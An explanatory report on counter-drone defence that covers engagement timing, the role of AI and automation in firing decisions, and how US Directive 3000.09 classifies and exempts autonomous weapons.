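# Counter-Drone Autonomy and the Role of AI in Military Command

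## How drones are stopped and what commanders decide

Counter-drone defence means finding, identifying and stopping unmanned aircraft. Armed forces call it counter-UAS. A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, includes the aircraft, the person flying it, the control station and the radio links between them. The threats range from hobby quadcopters over runways to propeller-driven drones that carry explosives for hundreds of kilometres and dive into buildings. Drones can arrive too quickly and in too great a number for people to judge each one, so counter-drone defence has become a practical test of how far artificial intelligence (AI) should help military commanders and how far it should act in their place.

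On 13 November 2026, several drones approached RAF Lakenheath, a base in eastern England that the US Air Force operates. *US forces repelled drones at British air base* (Slayton, 2026) relays a Financial Times account, based on several officials, that American personnel activated defensive systems and repelled about half a dozen drones. The newspaper also reported that Iran was suspected. Nobody recovered a drone, so it is unknown whether any carried a weapon. The Air Force's defences and the order of events inside the base are not public, but crews at defended bases follow much the same sequence, which can be explained with the example of a single drone approaching the fence.

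### The engagement sequence

An engagement is one use of a weapon or jammer against one target, from the decision to act through to the result. Before anyone can decide whether to engage, the defenders have to detect, track and identify the drone.

Detection is difficult because small drones reflect little radar energy, make little noise and can hide behind hills or buildings. No type of sensor is fully reliable, according to the US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a field manual for brigades and smaller units that has had a newer edition since May 2025. Bases therefore combine radar with radio receivers, microphones and infrared cameras. Brigadier General Matthew Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Defense Department's lead body for countering drones. He told CTC Sentinel (2026) that his staff were also testing a passive radar, which looks for disturbances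 in radio signals already in the air. It gives only a rough position, but that is enough to warn an operator. Sensors and software do most of the detection without human help, although the Army also posts soldiers to watch the sky.

Software then joins successive detections into a track, a running record of the object's position and direction. Tracking is largely automatic. In a 2025 Modern War Institute collection, D. Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler give the most detailed public account of how crews use these tracks. They describe an American brigade that defended bases in Iraq and Syria between August 2023 and April 2024 against more than 170 attacks by drones, rockets and missiles. Its crews read the bearing, altitude, range and speed of each track. These were often enough to tell a drone from a bird, a balloon or a friendly aircraft well before any camera could show the object.

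Identification means deciding whether the object is friendly or hostile, and a person usually takes over at this step. The Army distinguishes positive identification, which relies on observed characteristics of the aircraft, from procedural identification, which relies on where, when and how it flies. A drone near Lakenheath that matches no scheduled flight would fail the procedural test, but that alone would not make it an attacker. Both sides in a war may fly the same model, and many friendly drones carry no equipment that answers an electronic challenge. Even trained crews with good sensors make mistakes. Sprenger (2024) reported in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* that a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, and both missed.

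Intent is even harder to judge from a screen. During the 2026 football World Cup, US federal agencies detected more than 1,600 unauthorised drones around the American host cities, seized more than 700 and arrested about a dozen people, according to DroneXL (2026). The figures do not show what share of the flights were hostile, because arrests also depend on what police and prosecutors choose to pursue. Officials said they had spoken to nearly every operator whose drone they seized because they could not know the intent without asking, which a crew watching a track at night cannot do.

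Army doctrine divides the decision into two parts: whether to engage, and by what means. In Iraq and Syria, a team of nine or more people handled both in a base defence operations centre, the hardened room used to run a base's security. An officer confirmed the identification and chose the weapon. With early versions of the radar software, operators needed up to fourteen mouse clicks to examine a suspicious track and launch a countermeasure. Ferguson and Lemler thought this delay could be deadly against a swarm, though the brigade mostly faced drones in ones and twos. Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, likewise write that even with advanced American command software, people must identify drones, decide how to respond and defeat them manually. They are arguing for more automation and offer no measurements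 of their own, but the brigade's experience supports this claim.

After the crew fires, software often takes over again. Ross described the Bumblebee, a small interceptor drone that uses automatic target recognition in its final attack. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Defense Department) described counter-drone systems with "autonomous targeting" in which the warfighter keeps authority over lethal force. It is unclear from this description when the warfighter decides. Approving the launch of an interceptor that then steers itself is still a decision, but it differs from deciding whether to call off the attack a second before impact.

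Finally, the crew checks by camera or on the sensor display whether the shot stopped the drone. Other weapons keep tracking the target in case the shot missed. If it did, the operator assigns another weapon, repeating this until the drone falls or reaches the base. Sensors provide the evidence automatically, but a person usually decides whether to fire again.

### Effectors and the harm they can do

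Soldiers call the device that stops a drone an effector. Jammers disrupt the radio link between the drone and its operator, or the satellite signal the drone uses to navigate. The brigade in Iraq and Syria found them most useful against commercial quadcopters and reconnaissance drones, and less useful against attack drones that followed preprogrammed waypoints. A jammed drone may crash onto whatever is below it. Some jammers disrupt only selected frequencies, but a broad burst can also block friendly radios, and may even block the wireless signal that tells people on the base to take shelter. Jamming or faking satellite navigation signals can also mislead nearby aircraft that rely on them. Cyber takeover, where it works, causes less harm because the defender takes control of the drone and lands it somewhere safe.

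Lasers burn the airframe or its sensors. The beam must stay on the target for some time, and the brigade's early models sometimes only singed the paint before the drone dived. A beam that misses keeps travelling and could endanger other aircraft. Ross said that the task force was testing lasers with the US Federal Aviation Administration and that the lasers were gaining approval for use in national airspace. High-powered microwaves attack a drone's electronics and could affect other electronics in the beam.

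Kinetic weapons, such as guns, missiles and interceptor drones, destroy the target by impact or explosion. The brigade's 20-millimetre gun had a range of only about a kilometre. Its missiles could reach more than ten kilometres, but each could cost more than $100,000, roughly ten times the price of the drone it brought down. All of these weapons can drop debris on people below or hit the wrong aircraft. The US Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality* describes the newer version of the Bumblebee bought by Ross's task force as a "low-collateral" interceptor, but that description comes from a purchase announcement, not a test. The task force's July 2026 counter-drone handbook for non-specialists treats kinetic defeat as the last resort and the method with the greatest risk to bystanders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones,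 Big Problems*.

Commanders can also choose not to fire. Ferguson and Lemler report that the brigade's bunkers saved everyone inside them, even under direct hits. Where people can reach shelter in time, a commander can risk letting an uncertain track come closer before anyone shoots at it. There is less time to wait when protecting parked aircraft or fuel stores, which cannot take cover.

### Three levels of decision

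Arguments about whether a machine may "decide to fire" often run together decisions that different people make, at different times and on different grounds.

The operator decides what to do about a single drone. Suppose a drone with no identification is flying slowly two kilometres from the Lakenheath fence. The operator has to judge whether it meets the conditions for firing and, if so, whether to use a jammer or a gun. Sensors can inform most of that judgment, which the operator makes within seconds or minutes.

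The local commander sets those conditions, within the rules of higher headquarters and the law of the host country. US forces express some of these conditions through a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only drones identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority. Crews may therefore engage the unidentified drone near the fence under "weapons free", but under "weapons tight" they must wait until someone establishes that it is hostile. Commanders can also delegate the authority to engage to more junior people. According to the US Army, this allows a quicker response but raises the risk of shooting down friendly drones.

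Some of the rules may be built into software without the commander's knowledge. For several months in Iraq and Syria, the brigade's missiles self-destructed short of their targets or failed to launch when drones had come too near the base. Engineers had programmed these limits as safety features, in effect deciding how much danger to the base was acceptable, and had not explained them well to the units. Once commanders understood the settings, they changed them case by case according to the risk they were willing to take, and many more engagements succeeded, though Ferguson and Lemler give no figures.

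The higher commander decides what the defence is for and how much risk it is worth. *US shoots down Turkish drone after it came too close to troops* (Lee, 2023) reports that American forces in Syria shot down an armed Turkish drone in October 2023 after it came within 500 metres of US troops. The drone's distance and armament could not settle whether protecting the troops justified destroying a NATO ally's aircraft, which was a political and military question. Higher commanders may also move the drones' potential target out of reach, which a weapons operator has no authority to order. In autumn 2026 the Air Force withdrew its bombers from RAF Fairford, another base in England, days after police arrested several people near it on suspicion of plotting terrorism.

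Commanders make most of these decisions before a drone appears. The task force's handbook gives the example of Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, where people saw unidentified drones during a 17-day period in December 2023 and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere as a precaution. Slayton (2026), in *The Pentagon says drones are not a ‘silver bullet’*, quotes the task force's conclusion that by the time a drone is overhead, the defenders have already made or missed the decisions that matter most. So a machine that fires by itself under "weapons free" takes over the operator's decision to fire, but it still applies the commander's earlier decision to set that status. Whether it should also help choose the status, or the aim behind it, is a separate question.

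### Command, delegation and the loop

Command is the authority to set aims, accept risks and order force, and the responsibility for the outcome. At Lakenheath, it would include deciding that flights must continue during an alert, accepting the danger to aircrew, and taking responsibility if a drone hits a fighter jet on the runway. Choosing a jammer to use against one tracked object is a small part of carrying out that decision.

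A decision-support system is software that sorts information, ranks options or recommends an action that a person can accept or reject. For the drone at the fence, it might label the track a probable quadcopter and recommend the jammer because houses lie under the gun's line of fire. Most current systems do less. Grigoraș and Mușat describe them as mainly map displays with some audible alerts, and want future systems to consider collateral damage and the rules of engagement when recommending an effector.

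Delegation means giving a machine authority to act in defined conditions without a person approving each action. The base commander might allow the jammer to act by itself against any unidentified drone that crosses the fence between midnight and 5 a.m., when no friendly drone is flying. The commander decides in advance what to do in a class of cases, and the machine determines whether each object it detects belongs to that class.

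The "loop" terms describe a person's role in a single engagement. With a human in the loop, the jammer waits until the officer on watch approves. With a human on the loop, the system warns that it will jam in ten seconds, and the officer can cancel. With a human out of the loop, it acts before anyone could intervene. The same equipment can work in all three ways, and an officer who is nominally on the loop is effectively out of it when there is too little time to understand the warning. Officials also use the terms for what policy permits. In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), Colonel Marc Pelini of the Defense Department's counter-drone office gave his reading of the rules at the time, which was that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and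 engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so a weapon can meet the definition even while someone watches it and can stop it.

The task force's handbook limits AI to a supporting role. In passages quoted by Military Times (2026), it describes a tool that finds patterns in sensor data but "does not understand intent or consequences". Grigoraș and Mușat would give AI a larger role. They want people to keep the authority to identify a target, but would let the system choose and carry out the response to a confirmed one. They also accept fully autonomous action where the effector poses little risk or the threat is severe. A low-risk effector limits the harm from a mistake, while a severe threat makes delay more dangerous but does not reduce the harm of hitting the wrong aircraft.

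The dispute is over whether AI should only help people make command decisions or should make some of them itself. Defence against drones is the strongest practical case for letting a machine fire, but people disagree about whether that case also supports letting a machine set the rules for firing and the aims those rules serve.

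## How much time a drone attack leaves for a human decision

The case for letting a machine fire at drones has three premises: drones leave defenders only seconds to respond, they arrive in numbers, and a person can judge only one at a time. If all of this is true, people cannot approve every shot, and a defence that requires their approval will let some drones through. Grigoraș and Mușat similarly warn that manual engagement gives a swarm time to get past the defences. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, predicts that operators will have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

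Each premise is true of some attacks and false of others. Some simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

### Working out the time

The time for a decision is whatever remains of the drone's approach once the equipment has taken its share:

decision time = (detection range ÷ drone speed) − tracking time − effector time

Tracking time is the time the sensors and software need to turn a first detection into a reliable track. Effector time runs from the order to fire until the weapon stops the drone, including an interceptor's flight time.

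Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second and the radar detects it 3 km away. It will arrive in 60 seconds. Tracking takes 10 seconds and interception 20, which leaves 30 seconds for the decision. An operator who needs 6 seconds to judge each drone can judge five that appear together. If the radar detects them at 10 km, they take 200 seconds to arrive, which leaves 170 seconds, enough for the same operator to judge 28. The range has slightly more than tripled, but the number of drones has risen more than fivefold because tracking and interception still take only 30 seconds. At 1.5 km, the drones arrive in 30 seconds, which leaves no time for a decision.

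The speed in this example is realistic. According to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), the propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, reaches about 185 km/h, or 51 metres per second. The jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 and 600 km/h. Detection ranges are less certain. RTX states in *Birds, planes, drones* (2022) that its KuRFS radar detects even the smallest drones beyond 15 km, but this is a manufacturer's claim, and hills or buildings would shorten the range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, rates fire-control radars in general as poor at detecting low, slow and small objects, and cameras and microphones as short-range.

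The table applies the formula to these speeds, keeping the 30 seconds for tracking and interception and the 6 seconds per drone.

| Detection range | Geran-2 (185 km/h) | Geran-4 (500 km/h) | Geran-5 (600 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 28 s, 4 drones | no time | no time |
| 10 km | 165 s, 27 drones | 42 s, 7 drones | 30 s, 5 drones |
| 15 km | 262 s, 43 drones | 78 s, 13 drones | 60 s, 10 drones |

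A radar that detects a slow drone 3 km away gives the operator half a minute. It must detect the fastest of these drones 10 km away to give the same amount of time.

Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which hunt drones with vehicle-mounted guns, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. That is a fall of nine tenths, though the drones had become only about three times faster. The formula also helps explain this difference. If a team detects drones at 4 km and needs 18 seconds to track and hit them, it has 60 seconds left to react to a Geran-2 but 6 seconds for a Geran-5. The distance and preparation time are guesses chosen to fit the reported figures, but for any team with a fixed preparation time, decision time shrinks by a larger factor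 than drone speed grows.

In some respects, the formula overstates the time available for a decision. It measures the time until the drone hits its target, but a commander who wants the drone stopped a kilometre short of the fence has 20 seconds less if it flies at 50 metres per second. It also measures from detection, although an operator cannot judge a drone until the sensors provide enough data to tell it from a bird or a friendly aircraft.

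In another respect the formula is too strict, because the decision can begin long before the local radar detects anything. A Geran-2 needs about 65 minutes to fly 200 km, and a Geran-5 at full speed needs 20. If a national radar network identifies the drone as hostile near the border and tracks it from there, the crew near the target only has to decide when to fire and with what. Attackers try to deny defenders this early warning. Jet drones often have to slow down because they burn so much fuel at top speed, but Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) says Russia uses them against cities near the front, where they can fly fast for most of the way. Many also have radio links that let an operator change their route in flight. In November 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, assessed that a silent final approach might let jet drones get past some of Ukraine's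 acoustic sensors (reported in Vivdych, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, 2026).

Warning time has varied widely in combat. In the Modern War Institute collection, Ferguson and Lemler report that the American brigade in Iraq and Syria detected some of the larger fixed-wing drones several minutes out. Others hid behind terrain or among the traffic around an airfield, and the crews detected them only seconds away. CNAS finds that defenders usually go through the whole sequence "in a matter of minutes". Defenders therefore have only seconds against jets, drones that use terrain well and quadcopters launched close to the fence, but they have longer against a slow drone crossing open ground in view of a good radar.

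### How many drones, and how many people

The brigade mostly faced one or two drones at a time, few enough for a single operator to judge each one. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Russian strikes on Ukraine, by contrast, begin with waves of many hundreds of attack drones and decoys. These are meant to saturate the defences, which means sending more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one.

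"At once" is essential to that definition. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, the highest monthly total that Kyiv Independent gives. Spread evenly, that would be about ten an hour across the whole country. An operator who needs 6 seconds per drone can keep up with ten a minute for as long as their concentration lasts, and falls behind only when drones arrive faster. An attacker who wants to overwhelm human judgment therefore has to concentrate the drones in time and place.

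Each operator judges drones one at a time, so five operators who take equally long per drone and share the drones evenly can judge five times as many in the same time. If fifty drones arrive together at 50 metres per second, a single operator needs 300 seconds to judge them all, and the radar must detect them at 16.5 km. Five operators need only 60 seconds, and detection at 4.5 km is enough. For fifty drones at the speed of a Geran-5, the required ranges are 55 km and 15 km. A ground radar is unlikely to detect low-flying drones at 55 km. Over flat terrain, the Earth's curvature hides a drone flying at 30 metres from a radar on a ten-metre mast beyond about 36 km. The defenders would need airborne sensors, a network of radars or more operators.

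When more people defend a base, they must divide the sky between them, or two will fire at one drone while nobody fires at another. Ferguson and Lemler attribute much of the brigade's success to having each base's whole defence team in one room, but they doubt that a unit on the move in a large war could do this. Ukraine has instead divided its short-range defences among many dispersed teams.

Better software can also reduce the time an operator spends on each drone. The fourteen mouse clicks required by the early radar software in Iraq and Syria had little to do with judgment, and a better interface could remove most of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that learns to rank incoming drones by priority, so that an operator can approve or change the list instead of working out the order under fire.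 The US Army also wanted help with this step. Doug Bush, then its acquisition chief, divided the problem into detecting a drone, working out what to do and having a weapon to do it with, and thought the Army could improve most on the second, according to *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech* (Albon, 2024). But however good the software is, if identification is doubtful and takes 20 seconds, the 30 seconds in the first example are enough for only one drone.

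Approving drones in groups saves more time. For example, the operator could approve an attack on every object in a certain sector that is flying below 300 metres and heading for the base at 40 to 60 metres per second. If judging such a group takes 15 seconds, the operator can approve two groups in 30 seconds. If each group contains twenty drones, the defence can engage forty instead of five. But the operator no longer judges each drone individually, so if a friendly drone is flying home among the attackers, the operator has approved its destruction too. Group approval is therefore safest where the commander has cleared the airspace beforehand, and the operator should use the 15 seconds mainly to consider whether anything friendly could be in that sector. Approving a group before it appears goes further, towards setting rules in advance.

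Ukraine's interception rate against propeller drones peaked at around 95% in the period when Russia was launching the most, although automated systems had only begun to appear. The Kyiv Independent credits experience and cheap interceptors, including ones that a pilot flies through the drone's camera. This record counts against the claim that a defence with people in the loop must collapse under large numbers. At the May volume, however, a 95% rate would still let about 375 drones through in a month, which is a strong reason to want something better.

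A faster decision does not help when the weapon itself is too slow. CNAS points out that a laser can engage only one target at a time and needs time to turn to the next. Ukraine's ordinary interceptor drones had a top speed of about 300 km/h in July 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors*. They cannot chase down a jet drone flying at 500 km/h, whether a person or a machine orders the launch. Oleksii Kolesnyk, director of the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that the problem exists almost only for interceptor drones, since for conventional air-defence missiles a jet drone is "simply another aerial target".

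Missiles are scarce, however, and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. An operator facing a mixed raid has seconds to decide which weapon to use on which target, while keeping some of the best missiles for worse threats. The argument that humans have too little time therefore starts to apply to allocating weapons across the raid, as well as to each shot. But how many missiles to hold back for a later ballistic attack depends on what the commander is willing to lose, and the commander can decide that before the raid.

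### Older weapons that fire automatically

Navies and armies accepted automatic fire against incoming weapons decades before cheap drones became a threat. The US Navy's Phalanx, a design from the 1970s, is a six-barrel gun with its own radar that protects a ship at close range. In automatic mode it searches the sky, calculates from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, aims, fires and checks the result. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can order the gun to hold fire. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last kilometre in a little over three seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each burst.

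The US Army put the same gun on a trailer to defend bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, a mission it calls C-RAM. In Iraq, where friendly helicopters were also flying, crews generally had a soldier authorise fire. The gun tracked and aimed automatically, and the soldier mainly checked that no friendly aircraft was in the way.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, a ground-based missile system, reach much farther and offer a choice of modes. An Aegis crew can require a person's approval for each engagement, or can set conditions under which the ship fires by itself unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends a launch and waits for the operator. In automatic mode, it launches unless the operator intervenes. Both systems have been involved in shooting down aircraft that were not attacking anyone, and those cases are evidence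 of how well people supervise such modes. US policy nevertheless requires a special review of autonomous weapons but exempts supervised ones that defend ships and bases.

The precedents support automatic fire under a person's supervision, but they apply only partly to drones. Phalanx and C-RAM can identify targets largely by their motion, because almost nothing except a missile flies just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres per second, and no friendly aircraft follows the path of a mortar shell. Slower drones are harder to identify this way. A Geran-2 flies at about the speed of a light aircraft or a helicopter, and a quadcopter can move like a bird or a friendly unit's quadcopter. Jet drones leave less time for a decision, but they may be easier to identify automatically, because a small object flying low at 600 km/h resembles a cruise missile more than it resembles civilian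 traffic.

### What counter-drone systems now do by themselves

The most automated system that Ukraine has described in detail is an interceptor drone by MaXon Systems, part of the government-backed defence programme Brave1. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95% of the interception, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed-type drone, and that it succeeded under combat conditions in the Kharkiv region. UNITED24 Media reports that the system takes its tracks from the country's radar network. An operator selects a target on screen and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the area without a pilot, recognises the enemy drone, follows it and strikes.

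The 95% is the share of the work the machine does. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* that "the operator selects the target in software, one click," so the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. The ministry's announcement gives no success rate.

Even so, the design shows that most of the time saved can come from automating the flight. An interceptor travelling at 300 km/h takes a minute to cover 5 km. A pilot flying it by hand spends that whole minute on one target. An operator who only has to judge a track and click needs 6 seconds, and could send ten interceptors in the same minute. Removing the click as well would save only 6 more seconds per drone, and would remove the only point at which a person decides to attack the track.

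After the operator clicks to approve a track on a radar display, the interceptor still has to find the matching object with its own sensors near the end of its flight. If a friendly drone is close by, the software determines whether the interceptor hits that drone or the target. The operator's control over what is hit therefore depends on how accurately the interceptor can tell the two apart and on whether anyone can still call it off.

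Ukraine also has more than a dozen gun turrets near Kyiv that aim themselves using AI and computer vision, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer in Ukraine's air force, said they destroy jet drones on their final approach by filling the air in front of them with shrapnel. If such a gun could reach 2 km, a Geran-4 heading straight for it would cross that distance in about 14 seconds. Waiting for approval is most dangerous at this stage. But a turret that aims itself may still need a soldier's approval to fire, so the term "AI-guided" does not specify who makes that decision.

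American equipment follows a similar division of labour. A person launches the Bumblebee, which then steers its own final attack. The KuRFS radar supplies target data to guns, lasers and Coyote interceptors, and connects to the same Army command software that Grigoraș and Mușat criticise as manual. CNAS reports that some advanced systems use computer vision to compare data from several sensors and identify drones quickly. It expects American forces to need AI that manages the whole defence in a war with China, which would probably launch large mixed salvos of drones and missiles. This forecast draws partly on a tabletop exercise about Taiwan.

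In these examples, software detects and tracks the target, often helps to identify it, and increasingly pursues it without a pilot. In the accounts that describe the decision to attack a particular drone, a person makes it. This is hardest to maintain against fast drones at short range, where the formula shows no time left for a human decision.

### Why objects are an easier case than people

A drone is a materiel target, meaning an object rather than a person. Shooting a person by mistake may kill them, whereas the loss from mistakenly shooting down a drone is normally financial. Deciding whether to shoot a person also requires a different kind of judgment, because the law of war forbids attacking civilians, the wounded and people trying to surrender. Recognising surrender requires understanding what someone means by an action. A drone cannot surrender, and a defender mainly needs to know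 whose it is and where it is going.

If a base waits too long to fire at an incoming drone, people on the base may die. A force hunting enemy soldiers can usually wait, follow them or let them go, and often loses only an opportunity. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker argument for automating attacks on people, unless those people are about to attack.

Jules Hurst, in the same Modern War Institute collection, proposes that software that identifies objects may run unsupervised if the probable harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can limit the risk through control measures. He gives a spam filter as an acceptable case and a naval mine that has to tell warships from civilian vessels as a dangerous one. A gun that fires at drones is closer to the spam filter if it operates over an empty desert, in airspace closed to everyone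 else, but closer to the mine if it operates beside a working airport.

Crewed aircraft are the most serious difficulty. A weapon meant for drones could hit a helicopter or an airliner by mistake and kill the people inside. Ferguson and Lemler warn that soldiers who rely on their eyes, without a link to a radar network, are more likely to hit friendly aircraft, especially near airfields and friendly air corridors. An automatic weapon with poor data on the surrounding traffic would pose the same risk. Closing the airspace reduces the risk, but aircraft need to keep flying from bases such as Lakenheath.

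Shooting down friendly drones is a less deadly but more frequent problem, especially where both sides fly commercial models, as CNAS notes of Ukraine. Interceptor drones increase the confusion because each one launched is another friendly object in the sector the defence is firing into. Hurst adds that software lacks the general understanding to notice its own mistake and stop. A crew that shot down one of its own drones would probably hold fire and check, while a misprogrammed system could keep shooting down every drone of that model until someone switched it off.

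Tests may not reveal such faults, because software that recognises patterns is reliable only in conditions like those it was trained on. Similarly, the brigade in Iraq and Syria tested prototype weapons on drones that were made of different materials from the enemy's and were easier to shoot down, which gave the soldiers false confidence.

Finally, a drone that is shot down can still do damage where it lands. The land-based Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct, so those that miss do not fall back whole, but a defender cannot make the drone do the same. A Shahed weighs about 200 kg and carries tens of kilograms of explosive, which may not go off in the air when the drone is shot down. This hardly matters over fields, but over a city the defender may have to choose between bringing the drone down on a block of flats and letting it fly on towards a power station. Earlier detection helps here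 too, because a drone detected at 10 km may still be over open country when the interceptor reaches it.

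## What American and international rules say about human judgment

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot at a drone, and it leaves the department to decide how much judgment is needed and when. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive binds the armed forces but is not a law. The department can rewrite it, but must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain the change.

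The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so an automatic jammer can fall under it. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, unarmed aircraft or "cyberspace capabilities". A tool that takes over a drone's controls and lands it might count as a cyberspace capability, in which case none of the requirements below would apply. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, although *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending it to software that selects targets.

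### Three categories of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how advanced the machine is. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further operator input once activated, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode qualifies.

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum number of seconds for doing so. On a strict reading, the officer on watch must have time to notice that the gun has selected a friendly helicopter and stop it before it hits. A gun that fires two seconds after selecting a target hardly allows time to stop the first burst, though the officer can prevent a second. If the commander has closed the airspace and nothing friendly is flying, even a mistaken first burst does little harm, and the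 same gun easily meets the definition. Whether a weapon counts as supervised may therefore depend on the air traffic around it.

Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose the moment to fire and steer the final approach. An interceptor like the one from MaXon in Ukraine, which flies and strikes by itself after an operator clicks on a track, would be semi-autonomous.

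A specific target group is a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, not a type of aircraft. This distinction determines how the directive treats an operator who saves time by approving attacks on drones in groups. If the operator approves an attack on the twenty drones on the display, the weapon stays semi-autonomous because those drones resemble a flight of aircraft. If the operator approves an attack on anything that enters the sector in the next ten minutes at 40 to 60 metres per second, the weapon is autonomous because the operator has only described a class and the software selects the targets.

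Some cases fall in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. A defender has the same problem when a group of drones approved as a target splits up and mixes with friendly drones.

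The category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use the equipment. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to engage. That would make the drone semi-autonomous in use.

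The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous systems to a human "in the loop," operator-supervised systems to a human "on the loop," and fully autonomous systems to a human "out of the loop." The directive itself uses none of these three terms.

### What "appropriate" means

Under the directive, designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The department has never defined "appropriate". A 2018 American government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service called it "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The research service adds that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A base commander who orders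 an automatic gun switched on from midnight to 5 a.m., in closed airspace, has exercised judgment in this sense hours before any drone appears.

The rule is deliberately vague, as the American delegation told the United Nations in 2016. This vagueness lets it cover both a ship with three seconds to stop a missile and a drone crew that has watched one building all day. It also means that almost nobody can show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

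The engineering requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Its display must make clear to trained operators which actions they must take, which the system will take, and how to switch functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The people who work with the technology must be able to understand it. The American brigade in Iraq and Syria seems to have had equipment that did not meet this last requirement, as its missiles self-destructed because of safety limits that engineers had not explained well.

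The directive accepts some mistakes. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, and the directive states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before units receive it for operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

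These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. This partly addresses Jules Hurst's worry that software would keep repeating a mistake that a crew would notice, but someone must still notice the mistake before engineers can correct it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though the duty to allow appropriate human judgment still applies. A law passed for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

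The directive exempts four kinds of weapon and use from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets in local defence, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on installations with people in them or on platforms with people aboard
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
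- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets

The local-defence exemption closely matches the practical case for automatic fire at drones, which is that operators may have too little time or face too many targets at once. A weapon can be located away from the base it protects if it belongs to a networked defence, so interceptors launched from a field several kilometres away can qualify. But the weapon must meet every condition of the exemption, which rules out some weapons that look much the same.

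| Counter-drone system | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that homes in on a drone the operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
| Gun that fires by itself at drones attacking a staffed base, with an officer able to stop it | Operator-supervised | Exempt |
| The same gun on a crewed ship or vehicle | Operator-supervised | Exempt |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed boat on operations | Operator-supervised | Exempt |
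| The same gun guarding a depot where nobody works | Operator-supervised | Required |
| The same gun protecting soldiers on foot, away from any base or vehicle | Operator-supervised | Required |
| Gun at a staffed base that nobody could stop in time | Autonomous | Required |
| Interceptors that roam over a front line and pick out enemy drones | Autonomous | Required |
| Gun that also selects the people launching the drones | Autonomous | Required |
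| Jammer that acts by itself against drones | Autonomous | Exempt, even if unsupervised |

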